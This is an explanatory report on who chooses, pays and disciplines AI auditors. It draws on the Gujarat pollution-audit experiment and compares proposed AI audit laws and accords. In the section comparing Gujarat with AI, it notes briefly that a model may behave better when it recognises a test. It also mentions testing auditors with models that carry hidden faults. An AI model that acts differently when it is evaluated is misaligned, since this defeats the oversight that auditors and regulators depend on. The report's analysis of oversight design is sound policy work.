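Evaluators can limit which of their staff know confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The separation seems to work, since Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted Anthropic report when she wrote about it.

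Companies can also keep the data on their own systems, as pymetrics did, or offer the secure rooms and remote access that Casper and colleagues suggest. These methods protect the developer's secrets but not the auditor's test questions.

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. It could protect both the developer's model and the auditor's questions. The developer and the auditor first agree on a program to run the test. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, the auditor sends in the encrypted questions, and only the agreed results come out. This suits a fixed test with a numerical score. It would have been much less useful at OpenAI, where the researchers did not know in advance what they were looking for and had to keep asking for more records.

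An evaluator that publishes a redacted report could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full version. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one character produces a different code. A court or committee that later obtained the full report could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it. The hash would not reveal the report's contents or show that the evaluator's reasoning was sound.

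Many commercial secrets also lose value over time, so a developer could agree to release redacted evidence after a fixed period, once newer training methods had replaced the ones it described. The release would come too late to affect decisions about those models, but other researchers could use it to check the evaluator's judgment and decide how much to trust its next report.

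## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment and the rules proposed for AI

An evaluator with deep access and a right to publish can still depend on the company it examines. Anthropic and OpenAI decided which outsiders to let in. Employers in New York and large online platforms in the EU choose and pay their own auditors. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens to pollution audits when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. Writers on AI auditing often cite the results because nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI auditors. Lawmakers have begun to decide who will choose, pay and discipline those auditors.

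### How a client can shape an audit

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Suppose an adverse report would cost the auditor future business worth B. A false favourable report would cost the auditor S if someone exposed it, and the chance of exposure is q. An auditor who cared only about money would report honestly if:

q × S > B

If a client's business is worth $500,000 to an auditor and exposure would cost the auditor $2 million, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of exposure is above 25%. Few AI audits are checked again, so the chance is usually much lower. Most auditors also care about doing the job properly, which makes them more honest than this calculation suggests.

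A company can bias its audits even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors would find a certain fault 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the time. Picking one at random gives a 40% chance of finding the fault, but a company that knows the auditors' habits can hire the one who will miss it 80% of the time and truthfully report finding nothing. A ban on bribes or on fees that depend on the result would not help, since the company has paid neither.

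The company that issues a bond often pays for its credit rating. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study that compared the ratings two agencies gave the same companies, one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In AI, X changed auditors after its first EU audit produced nine negative opinions, though nobody has shown that the opinions were the reason.

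### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. The plant hired the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the air and water, and suggested improvements.

The system had several safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports.

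These rules did not produce honest audits. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but properly auditing a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them.

### What the researchers changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly put 233 plants under a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

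- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

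Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took repeat readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there had not known this might happen, so the researchers could measure how honest each system's reports were.

### The effect on reports and on pollution

The old system's reports were badly wrong. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for particulates, a common air pollutant. They reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

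The next table covers all the pollutants together and follows from the researchers' estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap between them | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Highest possible detection rate | 35% | 86% |

The gap shrank by 81%. The last row is the auditors' figure divided by the engineers'. This is the share of violations that auditors detected, assuming every violation they reported was real. If some were not, the true detection rate was lower.

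In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change. Missing reports are a more serious concern, because roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year. When the researchers adjusted for differences between plants that filed and plants that didn't, the new system still reduced false reports of compliance by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 before.

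Plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so they had less reason to cut. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

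Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300. They could not separate the effects of its four parts. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that those payments helped, but the researchers had not randomised their timing. The parts also depend on each other, so a law that copied only one might achieve very little. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little to take measurements would still have to invent them, and even a well-paid auditor could invent them if nobody checked.

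The researchers then promoted their findings within Indian government agencies and to the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. 3ie helped fund the study.

### What carries over to AI

The basic incentives are the same in AI audits. A developer that can replace its auditor has the same power over it that Gujarat's plants had over theirs, and the auditor can save money by testing less. Plants in both groups of the experiment also knew when the auditor was coming and could clean up for the day, much as a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

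The biggest difference is in measurement. In Gujarat, an engineer could test the same chimney again by the same method and compare the result with the auditor's. Some AI audits allow a similar check. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the employer's records, or run the same photographs through face recognition software. But there is no equivalent of milligrams per cubic metre for the danger posed by a frontier model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that measure what they are meant to are notoriously difficult to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. If two competent evaluators can honestly reach different conclusions, paying one for matching the other rewards agreement rather than accuracy.

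Planted faults might substitute for repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could test AI auditors this way by giving them a model with a hidden fault, as researchers have already done in experiments. It could then use the results to decide who gets a licence or a bonus. The regulator would need to keep inventing new faults, since auditors would learn to look for the old ones.

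Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms together offered to do more audits than the experiment needed. Only a few groups can evaluate a frontier model in depth, so random assignment might often produce the auditor the developer would have chosen, or one without the right skills. Each new auditor would also need time to learn how the company works. For complex cases such as financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year. That would suit frontier AI too, provided the developer couldn't dismiss the auditor early.

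Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, and plants cleaned up only where they risked a severe penalty. Honest reports about AI may likewise change little if nobody acts on them. Raji and colleagues, who compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes, treat the auditor's independence as one of five features that matter, along with the audit's scope, the auditor's access and legal protection, professional standards, and what happens after the report.

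### Who funds frontier evaluations now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers run most of the evaluations in their own system cards. Outside organisations ran about 166 of the 519 in the study. The same few organisations appear in different developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

The rest of the money comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders, and is more concentrated than chance would explain. A foundation grant frees an evaluator from depending on the developer's fee, but an evaluator with one or two large donors may find it hard to displease them. If a major donor lost interest, several evaluators could shrink at once. The study could trace only funding that organisations disclose, so it may have missed some payments from developers.

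Evaluators who take no money from developers still depend on them for access, and METR's researchers acknowledged that this had affected how they drafted their report on OpenAI. A central fund like Gujarat's would not remove that pressure, but some of the new American proposals include a legal right of access, which would.

### Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that under similar laws in California and New York, developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors. Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not start until 2028.

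The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each year, the developer chooses an auditor and may pay it, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result and neither has a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on site.

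The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, the documents that explain how developers manage catastrophic risks. Because the developer writes its own framework, an auditor could find that the company had kept all its promises without judging whether they were good enough. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on any for frontier AI.

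Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, with reasons for the redactions. The law entitles state officials only to the same redacted copy, so they may be unable to judge whether the developer redacted too much.

In some ways, these rules are weaker than the ones that failed in Gujarat. The audit provisions do not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor or give any public body the power to license auditors or ban bad ones. According to the technology vendor Carahsoft, the penalties for breaking the law are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. A lenient auditor would mainly risk its reputation. Publication may help here, because outsiders found many of the faults in New York's bias audits by reading the published reports.

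### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the government more control over auditors. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit on much the same terms as in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", or verifier, licensed by the Department of Commerce.

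A verifier would judge both whether the developer had followed its safety measures and whether those measures were adequate. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a finding before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about the recommendations, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether that was enough. Officials could read the unredacted report and review redactions that seemed too broad.

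The bill also has a partial equivalent of Gujarat's repeat readings, since the department could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. But the bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments, whereas every auditor in Gujarat knew that one reading in five would be checked.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Losing a licence could end a verifier's business, so S in the formula above would be large. But q could still be small. The bill calls safety measures acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and it would be hard to prove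 before a catastrophe that a verifier had got that balance wrong.

The developer would still choose the verifier and, if several were licensed, could look for the most lenient. The bill does not specify how verifiers would be paid, and it leaves rules on conflicts of interest to the department.

Lawsuits would put little pressure on verifiers. The bill protects licensed verifiers from claims over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. There is a reasonable case for some protection, because one claim could bankrupt a small verifier, and fear of liability may have led auditors of EU platforms to withhold opinions. Brundage and colleagues also support legal protection for auditors, but only for those who follow established best practice, and they warn against leaving a gap in liability. Under the bill, a careless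 verifier would keep its protection as long as it held a licence.

The proposals also differ on who could stop a dangerous model. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes a June 2026 draft that already included twice-yearly audits and legal protection for verifiers. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, which campaigns for such verification, reports that the draft would have let attorneys general ask a court to intervene. It also reports that Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or deter a release, while OpenAI preferred to give the government an advisory role. The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would require verifiers to report such a risk within 72 hours.

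The FRONTIER Act has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, but *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) says it leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

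The accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether a developer's controls work, and for an independent board committee to oversee the findings and the company's response. But Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that had helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and still say it had kept its commitment.

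Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain if the accord required accredited auditors, but the gap she describes is real. She recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent quality reviews. These measures would make it harder to hire an incompetent auditor, but developers would still choose and pay their auditors, as Schellman's clients do.

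### Assurance levels and an auditing profession

Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels would tell readers how thorough an audit was. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At the second level, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the developer.

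The levels would make it harder for a company to pass off a light check as a deep one, but the company could still choose the most lenient auditor at a given level. To discourage this, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on payment from the companies they audit.

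Brundage and colleagues' plan includes an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002 to decide who may audit US public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The companies still hire their own auditors, and Congress did not require them to change firms regularly, although three former heads of the US financial regulator had argued for it. The AI audit plan remains a proposal. Some of its co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which could benefit from more demand for audits.

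The UK government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance proposed a code of ethics and a skills framework for auditors, as steps towards certifying or registering them individually. Certification would help customers identify competent auditors, and the risk of losing it would give auditors more reason to be honest. But customers would still choose and pay their auditors. It is unclear how far the scheme has progressed since the roadmap was published.

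| Design | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who accredits | Who can sanction the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | State regulator | State regulator; inaccurate auditors also earn less |
| Illinois law | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | Audit provisions name nobody | Audit provisions name nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audits | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | Audit provisions name nobody | Audit provisions name nobody |
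| FRONTIER Act, verifiers | Developer, from licensed organisations | Not specified | Department of Commerce | Department of Commerce, by revoking the licence |
| White House accord | Developer | No rules on conflicts of interest | No required qualifications | Nobody |
| Brundage and colleagues | Developer, on standard terms | Alternatives to payment by the developer still to be worked out | New accreditation programme | New oversight body |
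| UK plan | Customer | Customer | Future certification scheme | Future certification scheme |

None of the AI designs takes the choice of auditor away from the company that needs the audit.

### Higher costs and weak standards

Desai warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers. This is a weak objection to the Illinois law, which exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. If a yearly audit cost $2 million, the smallest company covered would spend about 0.4% of its revenue on it. Cost is a bigger problem for the makers of hiring tools and medical software, many of which are small companies. Good audits cost more. The fee in Gujarat nearly doubled, but the old fee had been too low to pay for the measurements.

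A more serious objection is that a law can make weak audits permanent. If audits become compulsory before anyone knows how to do them well, the first auditors' methods may become the accepted standard, and companies will have little reason to pay for anything better. Raji and colleagues warn of this, citing environmental and social ratings, where vague criteria can turn certification into "cheap talk". Audits of EU platforms have already shown that broad legal duties can quickly become checklists.

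The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against this, because the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. Illinois relies on whatever standards the profession generally accepts, which could improve over time but could also stay low if developers keep hiring the least demanding firms.

Congress could bring the bill much closer to the Gujarat system by having the department assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. The bill already provides for licences and repeat assessments, and it would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. Assignment would work poorly with only two or three verifiers. But the bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers, and Congress could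 use those reports to decide when there were enough to start assigning them.
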